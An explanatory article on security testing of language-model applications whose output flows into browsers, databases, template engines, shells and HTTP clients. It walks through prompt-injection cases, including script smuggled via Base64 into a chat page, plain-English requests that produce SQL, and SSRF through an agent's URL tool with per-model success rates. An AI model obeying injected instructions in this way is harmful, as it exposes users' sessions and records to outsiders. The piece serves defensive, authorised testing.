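# Testing whether text produced by a language model can reach and trigger a dangerous component

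## How can a model's output become an attack on the software around it?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can do little damage to a computer system. But companies usually connect it to web pages, databases, email systems and internal services, and the application around the model passes its output to other software. For example, a browser displays the answer on a page, a database runs a query the model wrote, or an HTTP client (the part of a program that requests web addresses) fetches an address the model supplied. Some of this software acts on the text it receives, so an outsider who can influence what the model writes may also be able to influence what that software does.

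Security engineers have long called the underlying problem injection. For example, an attacker types part of a database command into the surname field of a web form, and the program unsafely inserts it into a query that the database then runs. If the text first passes through a language model, the model may reword it, decline to repeat it, or turn an ordinary English sentence into a command that the attacker never typed.

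A fictional helpdesk assistant reads customers' tickets, answers them in a chat panel on the company's site, and writes a short summary of each ticket to an internal page that staff open. Customers can therefore send text to the model, and the model's text reaches staff, whose accounts have far more access than customers' accounts do.

A *source* is any place where an outsider can put text that the model will read. Here, the sources are the ticket form and the chat box. A *sink* is a component that does harm if it interprets untrusted text as code, markup, a query, a command or an address. The browser that displays the staff page is a possible sink. The *payload* is the string that must reach the sink in a form the sink will interpret. *Emission* occurs when the model produces that string in its raw output, before the application handles it. *Interpretation* occurs when the sink treats the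 string as markup or instructions instead of displaying or storing it as plain text.

It is easy to confuse a model emitting text with software interpreting it. If a chat window shows HTML tags with their angle brackets visible, the browser has only displayed the tags as text. Some software has interpreted the tags if they disappear and the words between them turn bold.

### Five common sinks

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) surveys eight attack classes and reports that most web attacks have the same effect when they arrive through a model as when they arrive directly. An SQL injection, for example, exposes or alters the same records as one typed into a form. Most of the cases a tester will meet involve one of five sinks.

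| Sink | What it interprets | Usual name of the attack | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser page | HTML markup and JavaScript | Cross-site scripting (XSS) | Script runs in the reader's logged-in session and can read data held there |
| SQL engine, which runs database queries | SQL statements | SQL injection | An outsider reads, changes or deletes records |
| Template engine, which fills in pages and emails | Template expressions | Server-side template injection | The server evaluates an outsider's expressions and, with some engines and settings, runs code |
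| Shell, which takes operating-system commands | Commands | Command injection | Commands run with the privileges of the program that called the shell |
| HTTP client | Web addresses | Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | The server contacts internal services that the outsider cannot reach |

Unlike the other components, the HTTP client works normally during an attack, because its job is to request the addresses it receives. A browser that runs a stranger's script, by contrast, has treated text as code. The danger is that an outsider chose the address and a server inside the company's network made the request.

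### Where the flaw sits

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the vulnerability usually lies in a component that already acted on text without checking it, and that the model gives an attacker a way to reach that component. The documented cases they collect mostly support this. In an application that Fengyu Liu and colleagues examined, the program passed the model's reply to Jinja2, a template engine for Python, as the template itself. Anyone who could get template syntax into the reply could have the server evaluate it, and the same defect would exist if the text came from a web form. Johann Rehberger demonstrated a similar attack in the browser, using DeepSeek's chat assistant. A crafted prompt made the model output HTML containing script, the chat page rendered it, and the script could read the user's login token from the browser's storage.

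Pedro and colleagues studied chatbots that answer questions from a database. The attacker, a web user with no database access, asked in plain English, without any SQL, for the contents of a table of users. The model wrote the SQL query, a software library called LangChain extracted it, and the database ran it under an account with rights to every table.

That case also makes it harder to blame the receiving component, because the database worked exactly as designed. Programmers normally prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which keep user-supplied values separate from the query's structure, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that this defence is insufficient when the model writes the structure too. The mistake was to run whatever query the model returned under such a powerful account. The "receiving component" therefore has to include the code that connects the model to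 the sink and that code's permissions.

Permissions matter most where the application gives the model tools. The model can then act as a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that an outsider manipulates into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a teaching page from a maker of security-testing software, likens attacks on model integrations to SSRF because in both the attacker uses a server-side system to reach something they can't reach directly. Such an attack can work even if the model's output looks nothing like code. Sumit Shah reported in 2025 that a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking whose they were, and gave other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who asked.

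Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application, TicketOracle, to measure the effect. Its assistant answers questions about concerts and has a single tool, which requests a web address and returns the response. An administrative service on the same machine accepts connections only from that machine, so the assistant's tool can reach it but a remote user cannot. In April 2026 they tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each: probing a network port, reading user records, changing data, and changing data through an address that returns an empty reply. With no restriction on which addresses the tool could request, all 40 attempts succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and none succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the port probe and the empty-reply attack never succeeded, reading user records succeeded seven times out of ten, and changing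 data succeeded all ten times.

The ten attempts ran within one conversation, so they were not independent. For the three attacks with a visible reply, an attempt counted as a success only if the model both made the request and repeated the result to the user. If the model made the request but didn't report the result, the attempt would have counted as a failure, even though a request to a data-changing address does its damage either way. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap between 40 successes and none. The application and its unguarded tool were the same throughout, so a clean result with one model would not have protected an owner who later switched to another.

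The helpdesk assistant is also a deputy in a small way, even with no tools, because it can write on the staff page, which a customer cannot do.

### Prompt injection and improper output handling

*Prompt injection* is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application's input. In *indirect* prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads while handling another user's request, such as a web page or an email. Either form can lead to a sink, meaning a dangerous component. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to deployed systems, lists SQL injection as a danger of both forms whenever the model has access to a database.

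The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, includes improper output handling in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, defines it as a failure to check, clean and otherwise handle a model's output properly before other components receive it. Because whoever writes the prompt can influence the output, the entry compares the defect to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality".

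Prompt injection and unsafe handling of a model's output can each occur without the other. If an attacker gets the helpdesk assistant to recite nonsense in a plain-text chat panel, that is prompt injection, and it may embarrass the company, but no sink has interpreted anything. In an OWASP scenario with no attacker, a chatbot's model passes its reply unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

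Prompt injection and improper output handling do more harm when an attacker can use one after the other. In an example from PortSwigger, a user asks a model to summarise a web page that contains a prompt injection in hidden text. The injection leads the model to answer with a script. The application handles this output improperly by displaying it unaltered, so the user's browser runs the script.

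Published classifications separate prompt injection from flaws in the sink less neatly. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) match OWASP's risks to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, and place cross-site scripting and SQL injection under prompt injection. By the definitions above, both flaws belong with the sink. The disagreement is harmless as long as a tester asks separately whether an outsider can control the output and whether anything acts on it.

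OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August that moved improper output handling from fifth place to last, as LLM10:2026. LLM05 now means data and model poisoning, so a finding labelled "LLM05" is ambiguous without its year. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, the entry on improper output handling now also covers terminals that act on formatting codes in text, and programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output.

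The lower rank is weak evidence that the flaw has become rare, because a community vote carried three quarters of the weight and recorded incidents only one quarter. Invicti reads the fall as a sign that other risks became more urgent. OWASP's advice on prompt injection, which is still first on the list, also addresses model output. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

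### From the attacker's text to the harm

In *reflected* delivery, the model's reply goes back to the page of the person whose request produced it. In *stored* delivery, the application saves the model's output, such as in a report or a ticket note, and a later reader's browser interprets it. In *second-order* delivery, an attacker plants text in storage, and it reaches the sink only when a later request retrieves it, as when a model reads a planted document for another user.

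Whatever the route, an attack succeeds only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The attacker influences the model through some source.
2. The model emits the required string.
3. The string survives the application's handling in a form that still works.
4. The sink interprets it.
5. Someone suffers harm as a result.

Suppose the helpdesk's staff page inserts summaries as HTML, while its chat panel displays replies as plain text. A hostile ticket meets the first condition if the assistant reads it and the text has some effect on the reply. The second condition is doubtful, because the assistant's job is to summarise, and a summary may leave out or reword an odd-looking string. If the string does appear, the code that saves the summary may strip or alter it. If that code leaves it alone, the next employee's browser interprets it when they open the page, in a session that can open other customers'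 tickets. The same string would fail the fourth condition in the chat panel. Even if the panel did render HTML, a customer who typed the attack into their own chat would attack only their own session, and the attack would have to reach another person to meet the fifth condition.

An attempt succeeds only if every condition holds, so its chance of success is the chance of the first condition, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list. Suppose the attacker's text always reaches the model, the model emits the string in three attempts out of ten, and everything after that always works. Each attempt then has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the attacker can keep trying. If the page always shows the string as plain text, the fourth factor is zero and the attack fails, however often the model emits the string.

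Emission varies with the model and the wording, and often from one attempt to the next. Conventional code does most of the handling and interpretation, and it usually treats the same string the same way every time. A tester who sees nothing happen on the staff page learns little without knowing which condition failed, because the page remains untested if the model declined to write the string.

The severity of the fifth condition depends largely on authority. The factors that OWASP says increase the impact include a model with more privileges than the application's users should have, exposure to indirect prompt injection, and third-party extensions that do not check their inputs. OWASP also lists missing encoding, insufficient logging and a lack of rate limits.

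### Permission to test

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* advises organisations to test their language-model features, including previews, HTML rendering and database helpers, as part of ordinary security assurance. Testers need the system owner's authorisation and an agreed scope, preferably in writing. For the helpdesk, the scope would name the accounts and pages testers may use, the data they may write, the tools the assistant may call during the test, and a person to contact if something breaks.

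Testers of language-model applications can easily overstep the limits of a test by accident. A string in a test ticket can appear days later on the screen of an employee who doesn't know about the test, and an assistant with an HTTP tool can contact a company that never agreed to take part. If another firm hosts the model, that firm's terms of use also apply. Within the agreed scope, testers send inert markers instead of payloads, so a string that reaches an unexpected reader does no harm.

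## Why does a model often fail to reproduce a test string exactly?

A marker can reach the helpdesk's staff page only if the model writes it. *Output Handling and Downstream Trust*, a catalogue of test cases from the testing firm AppSec Labs, describes rendering as easy to confirm in a browser, and getting the model to emit the exact construct reliably as the manual part of the job. Small errors matter because a markup tag without its opening bracket is just text, and a tester who doesn't notice that the bracket is missing will conclude that the page is safe.

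### How a model copies

A language model can't copy a test string whole. It has to write the string again piece by piece, and nothing in that process compares the finished copy with the original. A program called a tokeniser first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are chunks of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model then calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

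Tokens often differ from the units a person sees. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a run of 300 letter b's, which one common tokeniser turns into 75 identical tokens of four letters each. Tokenisers also split long numbers into several pieces, which makes it easy for the model to change a digit when copying them.

To pick the right token, the model has to find its place in the original. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, describe two ways it could do this. It could work by position, so that the fortieth token of the copy comes from the fortieth token of the source. It could also work by context, searching the prompt for the last few tokens it wrote and writing whatever came next there. Researchers call the parts of a model that match context this way *induction heads*.

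Matching by context works well if every short stretch of the string is unique. Suppose the string is "red-42-red-57" and the model has just written "red-" for the second time. In the source, "red-" is followed by 42 in one place and 57 in the other, so those four characters aren't enough to determine what comes next. Looking further back would resolve the ambiguity here, but in a string that repeats the same block for hundreds of characters, looking a little further back finds only more copies.

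Working by position would avoid the problem, but it is difficult for most current models. RoPE, the usual method of encoding position, makes it much easier to look back by a fixed distance, but the distance between a token and its copy changes with the length of the string. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and this kind of encoding cannot copy every string of up to five characters, even when only two different characters are used. They also proved that two layers are enough in principle. Commercial models have many more layers, so their design doesn't rule out exact copying. The researchers attribute the failures to what models learn in training.

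They conjecture that real models use a mixture of the two methods. The direct evidence comes from a very small model they trained. Its attention patterns, which show which earlier tokens feed into each prediction, had signs of both methods, and its last layer regularly attended to wrong tokens near the right one. They also built a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose encoding gives each token a row and a column, so that a token and its copy share a column. After training on copying, it copied highly repetitive strings almost perfectly, while Qwen3-8B, a larger model with the usual encoding, still failed after training on the same data. This supports the idea that the failures come from how models handle position, although the two models also differ in other ways that could affect the result.

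### What repetition does to frontier models

Wen and colleagues tested five frontier models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. In one task, the models had to repeat strings made of only two symbols. The researchers chose symbols that each model's tokeniser treats as single tokens, so uneven token boundaries can't explain the errors. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, with 50 in each of five length bands. Some contained repeats nested inside repeats, and in others about 95 per cent of the symbols were the same letter. In another task, the models received 200 to 500 sensor readings from signals that repeat every 2 to 10 readings, and had to copy them into a Python list.

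Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings, even though all of the text fitted comfortably within the models' context windows. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below half. The researchers turned extended reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it low for Gemini, so the results mostly describe quick answers.

Length and repetition can increase together in such strings, so Wen and colleagues ran a further test on three of the models with the length fixed at 1,000 letters. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 letters to fill the string, then flipped each letter with a set probability between 2 and 30 per cent. The models were less accurate when more of the blocks survived intact, whereas a person would probably copy the more regular strings better.

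Guo and colleagues (October 2026) asked Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to copy random and repetitive strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly. When a string consisted of long runs of the same letter, or of one letter throughout, they sometimes ran far past the end or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 69 of 250 trials with single-letter strings, in 43 of 250 with long runs, and in none with random strings.

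When a test string repeats a single letter, the next letter is easy to predict, but stopping at the right length is hard. Guo and colleagues proved that in some simplified transformers with limited numerical precision, adding another identical token to a long enough run doesn't change the prediction. Such a model will keep writing the same letter past the end of a long run. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, but the team's small RoPE models had similar trouble. On strings of nearly 2,000 letters, they copied 97 per cent of random strings but only 26 per cent of single-letter strings, although the second figure varied widely between training runs.

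For a short random marker, the near-perfect results that Guo and colleagues found with random letters are a better guide than the results of Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues used strings that were repetitive by design and at least 128 symbols long, though their paper's title could lead a tester to expect trouble with any string.

### What length does

Even without repetition, every extra token is another chance to go wrong. Suppose the string has T tokens, and call e₁ the chance that the model gets the first token wrong, e₂ the chance that it gets the second wrong after getting the first right, and so on. An exact copy needs every token to be right, so

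P(exact copy) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_T).

This is the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, which Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses to describe how models generate text in general. So far it assumes nothing about independence. The usual shortcut is to assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every position, which gives

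P(exact copy) = (1 − e)^T.

If the model gets one token in a thousand wrong, it reproduces a 12-token string correctly 98.8 per cent of the time and a 400-token string 67 per cent of the time. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, the figures fall to 89 per cent and 2 per cent.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that this formula is wrong for ordinary prose. They say that most tokens in prose are easy to predict, and that errors concentrate at a few key tokens and tend to cluster. They propose two error rates, a high one for the key tokens and a low one for the rest. Their paper synthesizes other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

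Part of their objection doesn't apply to exact copying. Any wrong token spoils the copy of a test string, whether or not more errors follow, while a slightly wrong word in an essay may do no harm. But their point about unequal error rates still applies, because a model is much more likely to get a token wrong after a repeated fragment than in a unique stretch.

A short repetitive string can be a worse choice than a long distinctive one. Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that a model gets an ordinary token wrong once in 10,000 times and an ambiguous one wrong once in 20. It would then reproduce a 12-token string without error 99.9 per cent of the time if none of the tokens were ambiguous, but only 86 per cent of the time if three were. For a 400-token string with no ambiguous tokens, the figure would be 96 per cent.

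The formula also means something different at temperature zero. The software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same copy, right or wrong. A figure of 67 per cent then means that about two thirds of different strings of that length are copied correctly, not that any one string will get through on two attempts out of three. This affects how many attempts a tester should make.

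Haque, Gupta and colleagues tested much longer copies in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026). They gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers, some 28 digits long, and asked for Python code containing every number exactly. In one batch the code only had to declare the numbers as variables, and in the other it also had to add them up. Each batch had 1,100 runs at each list length. With 100 numbers, 44 per cent of the runs in one batch and 39 per cent in the other contained every number. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs did.

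Five of the eleven models produced perfect lists of 100 numbers in 66.5 to 100 per cent of their runs, and the other six never did, so the average of about 40 per cent describes hardly any of them. Size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, produced a perfect list in 94.5 per cent of runs, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion, never did so.

These results also test whether the error rate is constant. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models copied 100 numbers perfectly in 99 per cent of its runs. At a constant error rate, it should have copied 300 numbers perfectly about 97 per cent of the time, but it never copied all 300 correctly. Haque and colleagues conclude that accuracy on each number falls as the list gets longer.

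A limit on output length may also explain why the best models had no perfect runs. The larger gpt-oss model's best runs contained 269 of the 300 numbers on the shorter list and 271 of the 500 on the longer one. The smaller model's best runs contained 265 and 259. A limit is a likely cause because these counts barely change with the length of the list. Haque and colleagues raise this possibility for the 500-number lists, but they could not confirm it without the lengths of the raw outputs. If there was such a limit, the lack of perfect runs is weak evidence about how accurately these two models copy.

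In 45 per cent of runs with 300 numbers and 56.5 per cent of runs with 500, the model wrote something that looked like code but contained none of the numbers. An output limit would not readily explain those runs. Whatever the cause, newer models have since overtaken these open models, and even the shortest list is hundreds of times longer than a sensible test marker.

### Tidying and correcting

A model may also change a string that it could easily have copied. After initial training, developers train chat models further on examples of requests and good answers, which is known as *instruction tuning*. Haque and colleagues suggest that this rewards helpful, concise replies and so discourages reproducing text word for word. *ParaPO* (2025) reports that instruction tuning cut a Llama model's score for reciting passages from books from 16.0 to 1.8. The model had memorised those passages in training,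 so the result is only indirect evidence about text supplied in a prompt.

There is better evidence from programming that models change text they should leave alone. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short programs and asked models to fix them. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. On average, the models changed about 19.5 percentage points more of the code than the fix needed. Asking them to keep as much of the original as possible reduced this to 13.1 points, which removed only about a third of the excess. Because fixing code requires some changes and repeating a string requires none, these figures are better evidence that models make unnecessary changes than of how often they will alter a test string.

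*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read images by asking them to extract the text from pages in which some words were deliberately wrong. A model shown "prbolem" will often write "problem". On English pages with scrambled words, Gemini 3 Flash corrected none of them, Qwen3.5-4B corrected 27 per cent, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, corrected 59 per cent. Conventional text-recognition software corrected none.

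On the English pages, all of these models lost less accuracy when the altered words were random letters than when they were scrambled versions of real words. This is partly because the random version altered fewer words per page, but for most of the models that does not explain the whole gap. The one model that Lee and colleagues examined in detail most often rewrote words of four to six letters, changing up to 10 per cent of them, and rewrote none of more than seven letters. Reading an image is harder than reading typed text, so a chat model will probably make fewer such corrections, but it may still correct a string that looks like a misspelt word.

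Models can also fail when explicitly asked for flawed text. In an example from *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against a model's training, a model was told to misspell six listed adjectives but altered only some of them.

The changes add up if text passes through a model more than once. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports a test of 19 models on long editing jobs, in which even the frontier models had corrupted an average of a quarter of each document after 20 interactions. The errors were few but severe, and nothing drew attention to them. If the helpdesk assistant summarises a ticket and later summarises its own summaries for a weekly report, the marker has to stay intact through both passes.

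### Four failures that look alike

On the staff page, a refusal, a paraphrase, a reformatted string and a truncated string can all look like a test that didn't work. To tell them apart, the tester should search the model's raw output for the requested string character by character, because a curly quotation mark or a missing hyphen is easy to overlook.

| Outcome | What the raw output contains | How to recognise it |
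|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the model won't produce the text | The reply declines the request, often with a reason or an alternative |
| Paraphrase | A description, a summary or a corrected version | The reply carries on as if it had done the task, but the exact characters are missing |
| Reformatting | The string inside quotation marks or a code block, or with some symbols consistently replaced | A search finds the string intact, or finds it after the tester reverses one uniform change |
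| Truncation | The beginning of the string and nothing after it | Every character matches up to the point where the output ends |

The categories can overlap. A model might decline to write a string but still quote it while explaining why, and the application will pass the quoted string on like any other text. It is therefore best to search for the string before reading the rest of the reply. If the string is absent and the reply is a refusal, the staff page remains untested.

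If a model corrects the spelling in a test string, the result counts as a paraphrase even if only one letter has changed. A correction can look like a random copying error, but repeating the request helps to tell them apart. A model that is correcting the spelling tends to produce the same plausible word each time, while random errors tend to vary between attempts unless the temperature is zero.

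Truncation commonly occurs because the output reached a length limit or the model ended its answer early. Many model APIs return the reason the output stopped, and a tester should save it along with the output's length. Haque and colleagues could not determine whether a limit had cut their lists short because they lacked those lengths. An empty reply is harder to classify because it could come from a content filter, a technical fault or the kind of failure that Guo and colleagues saw with Qwen3.5. A tester can check the stop reason and error log for the cause.

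Published copying scores provide almost no information about reformatting. In the Python-list task, Wen and colleagues removed code-block markers before scoring. Guo and colleagues removed quotation marks, backticks and introductory phrases, and Haque and colleagues accepted a number anywhere in the output. These choices were sensible for measuring whether a model can copy, but they counted a wrapped string as a success. For a tester, the wrapper can affect the result, because a chat page may display characters inside a code block as plain text but treat the same characters outside it as markup.

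### Choosing a string that survives

A long run of one letter, which testers of conventional software often send because it is easy to spot in a log, is about the worst choice for a language model. A string such as "kq7vxw2mzt9r" is much better because it has 12 characters and therefore at most 12 tokens, no fragment occurs twice, and it doesn't resemble a misspelt word. It is also unlikely to appear by accident, so a search of the logs should find only the test. If the test needs markup around the string, the markup should be as short as possible, since the model has to reproduce it too.

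Other text in the conversation can also cause copying errors, because a model that matches by context can match against anything in the prompt. If a tester sends the markers "helpdesk-test-01", "helpdesk-test-02" and so on in one chat, they all begin with the same fragment, and the model may continue from the wrong one. Using a new random string and a new conversation for each test is safer.

Before putting the marker in a ticket, the tester can directly ask the same model to repeat it several times, using the application's settings. If the copies are exact, the model can write the string, and a marker later missing from a ticket summary was probably lost for another reason, most likely because the assistant left it out when summarising.

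## What happens to the string between the model and the sink?

After the model writes a marker without copying errors, several ordinary programs handle the text before an employee reads it. Each may add, remove or replace characters. This processing determines whether the employee's browser shows the marker as text or acts on it.

### One marker on two staff pages

To make the changes visible, a marker needs characters that have a special meaning to at least one of these programs. This one has 18 characters, and the worst it can do is turn a few letters bold:

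`kq7<b>vx"w2&mz</b>`

In HTML, `<b>` starts bold type and `</b>` ends it. An ampersand can begin a code for another character, and a quotation mark can end an attribute, which is a setting inside a tag. In JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, a quotation mark ends a piece of text.

Suppose an employee opens the staff page while the assistant is still writing a summary, and the summary is only the marker. The server sends the text in four chunks, each wrapped in JSON. The page unwraps the chunks, joins them, and converts the result from Markdown (a simple formatting notation that chat models often use) to HTML. A sanitiser then removes any tags and attributes that aren't on an approved list, and the page inserts what is left.

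In the safe configuration below, the Markdown converter treats HTML tags as plain text and the sanitiser is on. In the unsafe configuration, the converter lets HTML tags through and there is no sanitiser.

| Stage | Safe configuration | Unsafe configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model output | `kq7<b>vx"w2&mz</b>` | `kq7<b>vx"w2&mz</b>` |
| JSON encoding, one message per chunk | `{"t":"kq7<"}` `{"t":"b>vx\"w"}` `{"t":"2&mz</"}` `{"t":"b>"}` | `{"t":"kq7<"}` `{"t":"b>vx\"w"}` `{"t":"2&mz</"}` `{"t":"b>"}` |
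| Streamed text after the page joins the chunks | `kq7<b>vx"w2&mz</b>` | `kq7<b>vx"w2&mz</b>` |
| Markdown conversion | `<p>kq7&lt;b&gt;vx&quot;w2&amp;mz&lt;/b&gt;</p>` | `<p>kq7<b>vx&quot;w2&amp;mz</b></p>` |
| HTML sanitising | `<p>kq7&lt;b&gt;vx"w2&amp;mz&lt;/b&gt;</p>` | No sanitiser: `<p>kq7<b>vx&quot;w2&amp;mz</b></p>` |
| What the employee sees in the page | `kq7<b>vx"w2&mz</b>` | kq7**vx"w2&mz** |

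JSON encoding put a backslash in front of the quotation mark and left the angle brackets alone, because they have no special meaning in JSON. The page removed the backslash when it decoded the message. JSON encoding therefore keeps the message intact on its way to the page but does not protect the page from the text inside.

The two configurations differ at the Markdown converter. The safe one writes `&lt;` for each opening bracket, which the browser displays as a bracket without starting a tag. The sanitiser later turns `&quot;` back into a plain quotation mark, which is harmless because quotation marks have no special meaning between tags. A tester who searches the safe page's HTML for the raw marker therefore won't find it, even though the employee can read it on the screen.

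Many applications fall between these two configurations, with a converter that lets HTML through and a sanitiser that cleans it afterwards. Sanitisers commonly allow bold type, so the employee would see the same bold letters as on the unsafe page, even though the sanitiser would have removed a script. Bold letters show that the browser interpreted markup from the model, but not what other markup would get through.

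The final step can also be unsafe by itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a variant of cross-site scripting in which JavaScript already running in the page inserts the model's reply with an unsafe function. The helpdesk's chat panel avoids this with a function that inserts only text, so the browser doesn't parse the reply for tags.

### Encoding for the place where the text lands

Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that stand for the plain characters. Because different sinks give different characters a special meaning, OWASP advises developers to choose the encoding according to where the output will go. Here is the same marker, prepared for five places:

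| Destination | The marker after correct handling | What the handling prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Text between HTML tags | `kq7&lt;b&gt;vx"w2&amp;mz&lt;/b&gt;` | A bracket starting a tag |
| HTML attribute in double quotation marks | `kq7&lt;b&gt;vx&quot;w2&amp;mz&lt;/b&gt;` | A quotation mark ending the attribute |
| JavaScript string inside a page | `kq7\u003cb\u003evx\"w2\u0026mz\u003c/b\u003e` | A quotation mark ending the string, or a tag ending the script |
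| Value inside a web address | `kq7%3Cb%3Evx%22w2%26mz%3C%2Fb%3E` | An ampersand starting another value |
| Value in a database query | `kq7<b>vx"w2&mz</b>`, sent separately from the query | Any character changing the query |

Suppose the staff page also shows the summary in a tooltip, which HTML stores in an attribute called `title`. If the developer reuses the encoding meant for text between tags, the browser receives `title="kq7&lt;b&gt;vx"w2&amp;mz&lt;/b&gt;"`. The unencoded quotation mark after "vx" ends the tooltip, and the browser treats the rest as further attributes. Some attributes can hold script, so an outsider may be able to attack this page without any unencoded angle brackets.

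Correct encoding doesn't make every value safe. An encoded address stays inside its attribute, but it may still use a scheme that makes the browser run script when someone clicks the link. Similarly, a correctly encoded address can send an HTTP client to an internal service. In both cases the application has to check what using the address would do, as well as how it is encoded.

Encoding also can't protect an application that runs the model's text as a program. Jinja2 can automatically encode the values it inserts into a template, but in the application described earlier the model's reply was the template itself, so this encoding would not apply to it.

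The best time to encode text is just before it enters the sink. If the helpdesk encoded summaries for HTML before saving them, and the staff page encoded them again, each `&lt;` would become `&amp;lt;`, and employees would see `&lt;` instead of `<`. A developer might fix the display by switching off the page's encoding. The page would then be safe only if every program that saves summaries encoded them first.

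### Checks that run too early

A check works only if it examines the text in the form the sink will receive. JSON allows an encoder to write any character as a numeric code, and Go's standard encoder writes angle brackets and ampersands that way by default. It encodes the marker as `"kq7\u003cb\u003evx\"w2\u0026mz\u003c/b\u003e"`. A filter that searches this message for `<b>` misses the tag, which the page restores when it decodes the JSON.

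Markdown conversion can create tags that weren't in the text. The string `**kq7**` contains no HTML, but a converter turns it into `<strong>kq7</strong>`, and it turns Markdown links and images into tags that contain addresses. A sanitiser that runs before the converter never examines these tags, so the safe configuration runs the sanitiser second.

A later change can also undo a good check. On the safe staff page, the sanitiser correctly passes `&lt;b&gt;` as text. If someone then adds an HTML clean-up step that turns such codes back into ordinary characters, the text becomes a tag after the last check.

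The model can also do the decoding. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that in the attack on DeepSeek's chat page, the prompt contained the HTML encoded in Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model decoded it. A filter that looked for HTML tags in the prompt would have found none, so an application that checks its users' input still has to check the model's output.

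### Text that arrives in pieces

In the trace, the first of the four chunks ends with `<` and the second begins with `b>`, so no chunk contains the whole `<b>` tag. A filter that searches each chunk separately for the tag will pass all four, and the page will assemble the tag when it joins them.

Encoding doesn't have this weakness, because it replaces one character at a time and a chunk boundary can't split a bracket. The weakness affects checks for patterns of several characters. To find a fixed pattern of L characters wherever the boundaries fall, a filter has to keep the last L − 1 characters it received and search them together with the next chunk. For `<b>`, it would keep "7<" from the first chunk and find the tag as soon as the second chunk arrived.

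The filter also has to hold those characters back from the page, because the browser may act on a tag before the filter reports it. A tag with attributes can be any length, so no single value of L covers all tags. A simpler method is for the page to run the converter and the sanitiser on all the text received so far each time a chunk arrives.

Streaming can also hide an unsafe page from a tester. Some pages insert each chunk as separate HTML when it arrives. None of the chunks above contains a complete tag, so the employee would see the brackets as text. When the employee reloaded the page, it would insert the saved summary in one piece, and the letters would turn bold. If the whole marker arrived in one chunk, the letters would turn bold before the reload. Chunk boundaries can change between runs, so a tester should check both the live page and the reloaded one.

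### Correct form, untrusted content

Many applications ask the model for *structured output*, which is data in a fixed format, usually JSON, so that other programs can read it easily. The helpdesk might require a ticket number, a priority and a summary, and reject any reply that doesn't match. This reply matches:

`{"ticket": 4127, "priority": "low", "summary": "kq7<b>vx\"w2&mz</b>"}`

The ticket number is a whole number, the priority is one of the permitted words, and the summary is text. The format rules limit what an attacker can do with the first two fields, since the marker would fit in neither. But the summary field accepts any text, and the marker inside it is unchanged. A correct format also doesn't show that the request was authorized. If an outsider made the model write another customer's ticket number, the reply would still pass the format check.

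The same is true when a model calls a tool, because the call is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular open-source agent (an application in which a model chooses actions) with three tools. One tool checked permissions and then searched documents. If its argument contained a certain label followed by a colon, the tool passed the text after the colon to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. When a user asked in plain English for a search with such an argument, the model called the right tool with an argument of the right type, and the user's text ran on the server. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

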